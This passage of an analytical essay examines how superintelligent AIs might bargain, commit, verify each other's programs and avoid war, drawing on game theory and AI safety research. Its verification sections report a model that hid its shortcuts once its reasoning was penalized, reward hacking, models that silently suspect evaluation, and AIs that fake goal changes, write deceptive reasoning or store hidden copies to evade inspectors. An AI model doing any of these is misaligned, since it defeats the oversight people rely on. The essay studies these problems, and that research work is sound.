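Any promise between 0.5 and 0.7 can be an equilibrium. A would prefer to promise 0.5 and B would prefer 0.7, and the theorem does not determine which promise they would choose. If each committed to its own preferred promise, their commitments could be incompatible.

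Program games also remove the advantage of a surprise attack. In the earlier example, attacking first added 0.2 to either side's chance of winning, so no peaceful division was stable. But if B's program can read A's before either acts, it will detect a planned attack and can attack at the same moment. A then loses the advantage of going first, and the bargaining range again runs from 0.5 to 0.75.

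These results depend on the programs being binding. In a program game, a player cannot later replace its program, but a real AI might be able to rewrite itself once it was stronger. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether commitment devices would come from an outside body or from the players themselves. Superintelligences with no government above them would have to make their own commitment devices.

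The equilibria also ensure only that no party gains by switching its program alone. Among 20 superintelligences, several might switch together and attack the rest. The folk theorem alone does not rule out such an alliance, though Barasz and colleagues mention work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on programs that can also withstand groups of defectors.

### Changing what an AI wants

An AI could also make a promise credible by changing its goals so that it would want to keep the promise. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might do this if others could observe at least part of its utility function and if how they treated the AI mattered to it. In the preventive war example, A could give itself a strong desire to hand over 0.6 of tomorrow's prize. This would serve A's original goals, because A would get 0.4 instead of 0.3.

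A could also change its goals to make threats credible, for example by giving itself a desire for revenge. Or it might only pretend to change them. In a fictional example from Miller and colleagues, an AI changes its goals and later searches itself for a hidden mechanism that would change them back, in case its earlier self installed one and erased the memory. B would have to rule out such a mechanism before relying on A's new goals.

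### Building a joint successor

If A and B instead built a joint successor and gave it everything they had, they would no longer have separate armies to fight with, and neither could outgrow the other. In Dai's proposal, the successor would maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, though A and B would still have to bargain over the weights.

Suppose that they want to divide a universe worth 1, and that each values a share at its square root. If the successor gives A's goal a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w, it chooses A's share x to maximize

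w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x)

This gives A a share of

x = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Equal weights produce an equal division, and a weight of 0.55 on A's goal gives A about 60%. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, both sides would prefer any division that gave A between 36% and 84% to war, even if war wasted no resources. Any weight between about 0.43 and 0.70 would do this, so the AIs could disagree over the weight as much as they could over dividing the universe directly.

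The weights also depend on the scale of each utility function. If A doubled every number in its utility function, its own choices would stay the same, but the successor would count A's goal twice as heavily. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, adds that a party may exaggerate what it could get without a deal to win a higher weight. Transparency about the original AIs' strength and preferences might prevent this, but transparency about the successor's decision procedure would not.

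Weights work less well if each AI's utility equals its share of the universe. With a weight of 0.55 on A's goal, the successor would give A everything, because each extra bit of the universe would count for more if A got it than if B did. With equal weights, the successor would be indifferent between all divisions. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that a successor would choose the intended compromise.

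The handover could fail as well. If A transferred its resources first, the successor would start using them partly for B's goals, and B could keep its own. The AIs would therefore need to bind themselves to hand over at the same time, or to transfer small amounts in turn. A joint successor replaces a long series of promises with one agreement, but the parties still have to be able to enforce it.

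### When a compromise is not rational by the usual standard

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai found a problem with the original proposal. Suppose one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same kind of goal for staples. They cannot both succeed, but they could both fail if they fought a destructive war or each converted half of the universe.

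If their successor gives the goals equal weight, it will pursue whichever is more likely to succeed. Suppose it would have a 90% chance of success with paperclips and an 80% chance with staples. It would then always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that tossed a coin to choose the goal, since this would give the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 40% chance.

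But a successor that maximizes expected utility would not toss the coin. It would value paperclips at 0.9 and the coin toss at only 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8. In standard decision theory, a lottery between two outcomes can never be better than both of them. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to build only a successor that was irrational by this standard.

They could avoid this problem by tossing the coin first and then building a successor with only the winner's goal. To prevent the loser from backing out, they would need a binding commitment before they built anything.

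Dai's second example involves different beliefs. Two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs $1, which each could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different ones in mind. Separately, each would try its own guess, for an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, for an expected value of only 1.35, and would keep the money. Knowing this, the AIs would refuse to merge.

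### Parties with different beliefs

In Critch's solution, the successor judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. In the safe example, it would value the first AI's guess at 2.7 on that AI's behalf and do the same for the second AI's guess. It could try both guesses and give the contents to whichever AI was right.

Critch proves that a successor must do this for its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. It must also change the parties' weights as it learns about the world, multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the successor observes. The party that predicts better therefore gains influence.

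Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An equal split is worth 20 to each. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and gives it to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

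A robot that starts with equal weights can carry out this bet by updating them. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while dividing it scores 20. If the weights stayed equal, the robot would divide the cake, because giving it all to one person would score only 15.

If both parties have the same beliefs, their predictions are equally good and the weights stay fixed. An earlier theorem by John Harsanyi covers this case, and according to it the parties should maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Dai's original proposal therefore works best for AIs that agree about the world.

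Two superintelligences that disagreed would in effect be betting their shares of the future. Both might expect to gain, but the one that predicted badly could end up with very little. It would then want to take back its resources, so the successor would need full control of them before the bet was settled. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The result does not guarantee that either party will get at least as much as it could have had without the deal.

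### Would shared goals be enough?

In 2019, Dai argued that AIs could coordinate easily by merging their utility functions. The economist Robin Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and had written that even parties with identical values may coordinate poorly.

An example that Kalai and colleagues use for another purpose supports Hanson's point. A treasure is equally likely to be at any of three sites, and it takes two people to dig it up. One person knows only whether it is at the first site, and the other knows only whether it is at the second. They want exactly the same thing, but if they cannot communicate, they can meet at the treasure at most two times in three.

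Dai replied that most of the costs of coordination in the real world seem to come from differences in values, and asked Hanson what the other factors were. In the treasure example, the missing factor is communication, which AIs could presumably supply. Kalai and colleagues show that commitment devices could also supply it. If the treasure is at a person's own place, that person chooses a stubborn device, which goes there. Otherwise, the person chooses a flexible device. A flexible device follows a stubborn one, and two flexible devices go to the third place, so the two people always find the treasure.

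Dai also gave an argument that did not depend on merging. AI designers, or competition among AIs, could eventually explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution has. Some of those minds would be much better than humans at coordination, which would give them an advantage over their rivals. Dai acknowledged that the winners might instead have sacrificed coordination for some other strength, but saw no particular reason to expect this.

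One reader objected that evolution often rewards organisms that enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that the argument concerned cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual, which FairBot and the joint successor are meant to provide. This answers the objection if such mechanisms work, but it doesn't resolve Hanson's doubt about whether AIs would have them.

Another reader thought the main obstacle to human cooperation was deciding how to divide the gains, citing children fighting over a toy and countries going to war. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem, and suggested that AIs able to examine their own utility functions could divide the gains by formal rules. The folk theorem supports Dai on enforcement, since binding conditional commitments are enough to make an efficient peace possible. But these commitments also make many divisions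 possible, and the AIs would still have to agree on one of them or on a rule for choosing it.

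## Could one AI verify what another would do?

In a program game, each player automatically sees the other's real program. In a dispute between two AIs, each would have to get that program from a rival that could gain by faking it. Suppose that A, in the preventive war example, promises B 0.6 of tomorrow's prize and sends B a file containing its decision procedure. Before relying on the promise, B has to establish that the file is what actually runs A and controls its resources, and work out from it what A will do tomorrow. B also has to rule out a hidden copy of A, or a successor that A builds overnight, that would act differently.

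### Is this the program in control?

The simplest deception would be for A to send B a harmless program while a different program commands A's forces. Computer security researchers work on a smaller version of this problem, because a customer who sends a question to an AI company can't see which model answers it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic solution. A company publishes a file that commits it to a model by fixing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a neural network responds. It can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on a model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking a proof for a request of 1,024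 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes much more computing, with an overhead per chip of about 72 times normal use, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Anthropic also does not guarantee that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code all match.

A could use this method to prove which model wrote a message, and the proofs are designed to reveal nothing about the model's weights. But that would not prove that the model controls anything. A could use the committed model to write its messages and a different one to run its weapons.

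Special hardware can certify more directly what a machine is doing. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that some chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA let a machine produce signed certificates of exactly which code it is running. If the computer that operates A's weapons produced such a certificate, B would learn what code controls them, provided B trusted the chip. B would have little reason to trust a chip A had designed, so the two might have to build the hardware together, each watching the other.

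The two AIs could also use a neutral server. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how two parties who distrust each other can share an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. The method draws on the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. The parties agree in advance on open-source code for the enclave to run. Two AIs could agree on an inspection program, load A's weights and B's tests, and have the server release only the results. This would be a practical form of the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest. The server would be neutral only if neither AI could tamper with it, and it could enforce a deal only if it also controlled some of their resources.

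Superintelligences might also break the cryptography that these methods rely on. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a US government statement that AI companies' findings weaken some of the cryptography now in use. An AI that broke a signature system could forge its certificates, so each side would need a system it was confident the other couldn't break, even if the other was better at mathematics.

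### Why neural networks are harder to read than short programs

The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will, and a proof system can follow that one-sentence rule step by step. A neural network has no such rule written in it. Its developers choose a training process, which adjusts billions of weights until the network performs well. If training produces a disposition to keep promises, that disposition is spread across the weights in a form that nobody wrote and that may be hard to find.

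Marcellino objected to the idea that superintelligences would cooperate by proving statements about each other's source code. If the source code is really a neural network, Marcellino argued, formal methods may not apply to it, and the problem may take too much computation to solve. One reader replied that superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, might no longer be neural networks.

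Testing can't fully replace proof. A network that recognizes 100,000 different tokens could receive 10^100 possible messages of just 20 tokens, far more than anyone could try. A FlashProve proof establishes only what a model did with one message, but B needs to know what A will do in circumstances that neither has seen.

B might instead learn to predict A from its past behavior. This would work for situations that recur. But an AI that planned to break its promises once it became stronger would have reason to keep them until then, so a good record would be weak evidence that A would still keep its promises after it gained the advantage.

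In the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Jonathan Paulson compared AIs reading each other's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, since either would require a much better understanding of what the code or the scan means. Paulson also doubted that AIs could merge their utility functions, because they may not have explicit ones. One AI could run a copy of another to see what it would do, but Paulson expected that keeping the copy safely contained would be as hard for AIs as it is for humans.

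The comparison is persuasive about meaning but less so about access. An MRI scan is a blurred picture of a brain, whereas a copy of a network's weights can be exact. An inspector can also run the copy thousands of times from the same starting point, change one part and see what happens, which nobody can do with a human brain.

Adele Lopez replied to Paulson that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the value of coordination and could overcome the obstacles to it, perhaps by solving interpretability, the problem of understanding what happens inside a neural network. Lopez doesn't explain how an AI would solve it. A superintelligence would surely be better at this than people are, but the AI it inspected would be more intelligent too.

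### How well can people read today's models?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an inspector can't rely on that reasoning to show what a model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalized a model when its written reasoning mentioned taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

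An AI in a dispute would have a reason to create the same problem deliberately. If B offered A better terms when A's written reasoning looked peaceful, A could train itself to write peaceful reasoning without changing what it would do.

Models may also become less reliant on writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

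Lindsey concludes that inspecting models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it works, is becoming more urgent. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

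Partial methods are making progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

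Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, meaning it gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes, small detectors that read the model's activations, to catch this as it happens.

Lindsey says Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

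These methods are better at finding a bad intention than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment (a model having goals its developers did not intend) but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". For a peace agreement, B has the harder task of establishing that nothing in A will lead it to break its promise, even through plans A has not yet formed.

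These studies don't prove that superintelligences would be unable to read one another. They tested how well people and present-day AI tools can read models that developers did not design mainly to be easy to inspect. The research does show that having a copy of a neural network isn't enough to understand it, since people can already copy these models exactly but still can't predict with confidence what they will do.

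### Building something easier to read

Two superintelligences could each build a successor designed for inspection, with its goals stored separately from its knowledge and skills. They could also build a joint successor, as Dai proposed. They might then need to understand only a machine whose design they had chosen, rather than each other's existing minds.

If this design made an AI worse at everything else, the AI would be at a disadvantage in a fight. Timing is another difficulty. Clifton points out that early AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or examine a rival's inner workings. Until then, they might be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment.

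An easier option is to delegate only the promise. A could transfer 0.6 of tomorrow's prize to a simple program whose only function is to hand it to B on the agreed date. B could check every line of the program without understanding the rest of A. This is similar to the escrow accounts that people use when buying a house.

But the simple program would have to keep control of the prize when A was strongest, and A might be able to deceive the program or destroy its hardware. The program would also be limited to promises that are easy to define. A short program can release a share of territory on a set date, but it can't tell whether a failure in B's power grid was an accident or an attack by A. An agent that could tell might be as hard to inspect as A itself.

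### Hidden copies and later successors

Suppose B has read A's program perfectly and knows that this program controls all of A's known machines. A could still have stored another version of itself elsewhere, with instructions to start running once A had grown stronger. Copying an AI is as easy as copying a file, and a stored file uses no power that B could detect. The bargaining theory barely covers this problem because human governments can't hide copies of themselves.

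Proposals for treaties between countries on AI development face a similar problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives example rules. Countries would report every AI system during and after training, and commit each saved version cryptographically to at least one independent body. The commitment would tie the country to that exact version without revealing its contents. Countries would also need approval before deploying a system, even internally.

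Such rules would make it harder to alter a declared AI and deny it later, but they would not reveal an undeclared one. To find undeclared AIs, inspectors would have to know where the computing hardware was and what it was doing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for this are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause AI training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

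Superintelligences could presumably build better tools, and their search would be easier because a hidden copy of A can do little damage until it has machines to run on. B might therefore be able to tolerate hidden files if it could account for all the large data centers, power plants and factories. This would require transparency about A's strength as well as its decision procedure. The remaining danger is that a hidden copy would seize machines that B had already inspected. To prevent this, the agreed program would have to defend A's resources against other versions of A, including any successors it built later.

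### Would detection improve faster than deception?

Greater intelligence would help both the inspector and the AI trying to fool it. The inspector could examine a copy as often as it liked, and could refuse to deal with any AI that would not rebuild itself to be easier to inspect. The deceptive AI could design itself to evade the inspector's methods, and would need to find only one weakness in them. It might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. The unspoken beliefs found in Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that models can already suspect a test without saying so, but also that inspectors can sometimes detect this. No study has measured which side would gain more as both became superintelligent.

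Inspection would not have to be perfect to keep the peace. In the preventive war example, A gets 0.4 by keeping its promise, 0.3 if B catches it planning to cheat and attacks, and 0.7 if it cheats undetected. If B catches a cheater with probability d, cheating is therefore worth

0.3d + 0.7(1 − d) = 0.7 − 0.4d

This is less than 0.4 if d is above 0.75, so an inspection that caught cheaters more than three quarters of the time would give A a reason to be honest. The inspection would have to be better if successful cheating paid more:

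| What A gets from undetected cheating | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7, its war value tomorrow | 75% |
| 1, all of tomorrow's prize | 86% |
| 2, both days' prizes | 94% |

The last row resembles a case where a supposedly joint successor secretly works for A and takes everything once B has handed over its resources. False alarms could also cause war. If the inspection wrongly accused an honest A 10% of the time and B attacked each time, the two would fight 10% of the time even though A was honest.

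The calculation assumes the detection rate is fixed and known to both sides. In practice, B might estimate it by testing its methods on deceptive AIs it had built. A rival superintelligence could have invented a kind of deception that those tests did not cover. B's methods might then catch 95% of the cheaters in its tests and have almost no chance of catching A.

### Limits on computation

Even an honest AI might be unable to show others everything they wanted to know. Clifton considers complex AI civilizations in the far future, whose willingness to fight might depend on factors that are hard to summarize. The only way to learn how such a civilization would act might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it in many hypothetical situations. Others might also find it hard to verify that the private information it disclosed was genuine.

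If A's response to a crisis depended on whether each of 20 events happened, there would be 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. Without a shortcut, simulating A's decision in every combination would take about a million times as much computation as A needed to make one decision. A's response might also depend on what B did, in which case each simulation would have to include B.

B could avoid much of this work if it only needed to know that A would keep a particular promise. A simple program holding the promised share would do the same thing in all million cases. But B could not learn from such a program how much A wanted the prize or how much damage A would accept to get it, because those facts are about A itself. Limits on computation may therefore hinder transparency about preferences more than transparency about decision procedures. Each superintelligence might be able to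 check the other's promises but still have to guess how much the other would concede to avoid a war.

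## Can agents that read each other's plans still end up fighting?

Suppose two AIs know each other's strength and preferences, and each can make binding commitments that the other can verify. They may still fight if each has to commit before seeing the other's commitment. Clifton calls this miscoordination and adds it to Fearon's causes of war between rational parties. It does not arise in the version of Fearon's model where one side makes a demand and the other responds, because the second side sees the demand before it decides.

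### A peaceful deal that both sides miss

A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each must commit to demanding either 40% or 60% of it before seeing the other's choice. Each gets what it demanded unless both demand 60%, in which case they fight and destroy the prize. If both demand 40%, the remaining 20% goes to waste.

| | B demands 40% | B demands 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40% | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.4 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 |
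| A demands 60% | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | Both get 0 |

There are two peaceful equilibria that waste nothing. In each, one side demands 60% and the other 40%, but A prefers one and B the other. If A thinks B will demand 40% with probability 0.7, demanding 60% gets A 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 on average, while demanding 40% guarantees 0.40, so A demands 60%. If B reasons the same way, both demand 60%, and they fight and get nothing.

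This war is not a Nash equilibrium, because either side would have done better by demanding 40%. Both made the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Accurate beliefs would not guarantee peace, because the game has another equilibrium in which each side demands 40% with probability 2/3. Both sides know these odds, and they still fight one time in nine.

Letting programs read each other does not necessarily help them avoid conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their employers. The first employer values a meeting in slot 1 at 3 and in slot 2 or 3 at 1. The second values a meeting in slot 2 at 3 and in slot 1 or 3 at 1. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both employers get 0.

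Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose each expects the other's program to insist on its own employer's favorite slot and yield only to a program that never yields. Each assistant's best response is then to submit a program that never yields. Both do so, and the meeting never happens.

### The race to commit first

If A could bind itself to demand 60% and prove this to B before B chose, B would demand 40%. B would like to do the same to A, so each has a reason to commit first. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

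Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AIs that choose purely by expected consequences could be drawn into a race to commit. The outcome depends on how much each AI has learned about the other when it commits, which may not match the order in which they commit. An AI that first works out what its rival will do may find that its best choice is to give in. It therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the rival, when it is also more likely to make a mistake.

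In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They adopt slightly different standards of fairness, meet many years later and end up in all-out war. The standards Kokotajlo mentions are the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

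These rules can produce similar splits and still cause a war. Suppose A's utility equals its share of the prize, B's utility equals the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives A about 67%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 62% and B about 38%. If A insists on the first rule and B on the second, their demands add up to 105% of the prize.

One objection to worrying about commitment races is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and that people do fight where no authority restrains them. But he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he describes the post's claims as weakly held.

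### Why waiting may not help

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes what two AIs might do before they bargain. Each can bind itself to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments. It can also prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has committed to.

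Verifying a commitment may take time, so two AIs can lock in incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done. DiGiovanni (2026) gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. In the example, two AIs each bind a successor during this delay to demand 60% of the same resource.

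The model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, which rules out Fearon's two main causes of war. It does not assume that the AIs have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that they will reach an equilibrium.

B could avoid a clash by waiting to see A's commitment. Suppose A registers its program on a server that both trust, and B can read it there before choosing. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, points out that A might write its program to demand more from a rival that has looked, since such a rival is probably willing to adapt. In the 40–60 example, A's program would then demand 60%, and B would get 0.40. If B commits without looking, it expects 0.42. B may therefore prefer not to look, and may cut off its own access to the server to show A that it can't be influenced.

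B could instead commit to demanding 60% but lowering its demand to 40% if the two programs clash. A would then have a reason to demand 60% from any program with such a clause. Anticipating this, B may leave the clause out.

Superintelligences could avoid conflict if they knew that they reasoned alike and would make the same choice. A and B would then both demand 40%, since matching demands of 60% would leave them with nothing. But DiGiovanni thinks that even AIs with the same decision theory may differ in how they model the dispute or in which evidence they notice, so they could make different choices and could not safely assume that they would choose alike.

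Experience might make the AIs' beliefs more accurate. Economists have proved that, under some conditions, players who learn from repeated play approach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that an AI's record may come from disputes with much lower stakes, and that the AI may since have changed its mind about how others reason. This reply is good for a single unprecedented dispute over the universe, but weaker for AIs that bargain with each other every day. DiGiovanni does not argue that clashes are inevitable or use the model to estimate how often they would happen.

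### Can an AI make it pointless to race?

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. If B's policy is never to reward a rival for committing first, A gains nothing by racing to commit. But Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so AIs may also race to become updateless. If A and B both started with the 0.7 estimate and became updateless, both could stick to a demand of 60% even after seeing each other's demands.

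*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes agents that reconsider their commitments when they discover possibilities they had never thought of. This could help an AI that committed before it knew of any way to make a clash less destructive, but not in the 40–60 example, where both AIs had already considered every outcome.

A different approach is to punish unfair demands just enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose B thinks an even split is fair, A demands 60%, and A gets nothing if they fight. B could accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise fight. A would then average slightly less than 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, so it would do better to ask for half. But if A sincerely thinks 60% is fair and refuses to take less, they fight about one time in six.

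*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, suggests punishing overlapping demands in proportion to the overlap. Each AI commits without looking at the other's commitment. If their demands add up to more than the whole prize, each destroys part of the other's share, and destroys more the further its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so they waste only 6% of the prize. If both demand 60%, each ends up with 20%.

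The post relies on superintelligences guessing each other's demands accurately enough that any overlap is small. Its author later noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An AI might do better by making an exception and giving in to rivals that became inflexible before they could have known about the exception. If AIs make such exceptions, they may benefit from becoming inflexible after all.

### Making a clash less destructive

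AIs that cannot be sure of making compatible demands might still agree on what to do when their demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert.

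Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert. By default both countries arm, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their delegates to make any demand without an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as just as bad as a war, for example by paying them accordingly.

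| Demands | Payoffs with armies | What the delegates are paid for | Countries' actual payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. The countries get the same result in every case except a clash, which now does no harm. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, because otherwise an armed country could take advantage of an unarmed one.

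Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries do not need to know how likely a clash is.

Both sides may be too optimistic to agree on a deal. If A and B each thought the other was 90% likely to demand 40% of the prize, each would expect 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from demanding 60%, and no division could give both that much. They could still agree to make a clash less destructive, since neither would have to lower its demand.

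Two AIs could apply this idea through a simulated war. They would bargain as they otherwise would have, but if they failed to agree, they would simulate the war and accept its result. Like the lotteries discussed earlier, this would keep each side's chance of winning and avoid the costs of fighting, but only if the loser could not start a real war afterward.

Another application is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an AI adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested ways to give language models such goals. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.

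Alice can now threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed. Alice must be able to verify that the agent will respond to both threats alike. Because equal responses would give her no reason to prefer the harmless threat, DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. Alice could then achieve as much with a threat that takes slightly fewer resources.

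A safe Pareto improvement need not bring peace. DiGiovanni describes two AIs bargaining over a successor's values. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. As a fallback, they might agree that each will try to seize power without using the device. They would still fight, but less destructively.

### Promises that others can check afterward

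Surrogate goals require one AI to verify another's decision procedure, which may be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. In its example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole passage, including waters that belong to the other, and can either announce its claim or send its navy. Claiming the whole passage is always worse for a country acting alone, so by default both claim only the disputed part.

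The countries agree to play a token game first. Each writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have promised to carry out a particular plan for each combination, but what they write has no other effect. If one writes "navy" and the other "announce", both claim the whole passage and hold a lottery to decide which of them sends its navy. The country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of gaining 8 and a one-third chance of losing 1, for an average of 5. The other averages 2, instead of the 0 it would have got by default.

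| What they write | Default payoffs | Average payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| "Navy" and "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same reasons for writing "navy" or "announce" as they had for taking those actions. (The paper lists −5.5 for a clash, but its formula gives −4.) After a clash, the countries toss a coin to decide whether to both announce or fight, which gives an average payoff of −4. This halves the risk of war without requiring either country to reveal how it makes decisions.

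Something still has to enforce the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest courts or the threat of a damaged reputation. Two superintelligences alone in the world would have neither, but a simple program, like the one described earlier for handing over a promised share, might be enough to hold the loser to the result.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments, which make such agreements possible in many more situations. In one scheme, two players of Chicken sell an outsider the right to collect 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they choose a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay the 24. Their combined loss of 18 is as bad as the crash would have been, so their incentives do not change.

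If the outsider thinks that each player will write "dare" with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67. The players share this amount whatever happens next. Value that a crash would have destroyed goes to the outsider instead. The scheme needs an outsider, as does the loan that could prevent a preventive war.

### Which fallback would they choose?

A and B could agree that a less destructive clash would be better than war and still disagree about which alternative to use. If war would give A a 60% chance of the prize, A might insist on a lottery with those odds, while B held out for even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognized this problem. In experiments on random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to make it worse.

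DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each AI submits a program containing its original strategy and a list of fallback outcomes it would accept if the original strategies clashed. The list can depend on the other AI's program. If the two lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome on both lists. If not, the original strategies take effect.

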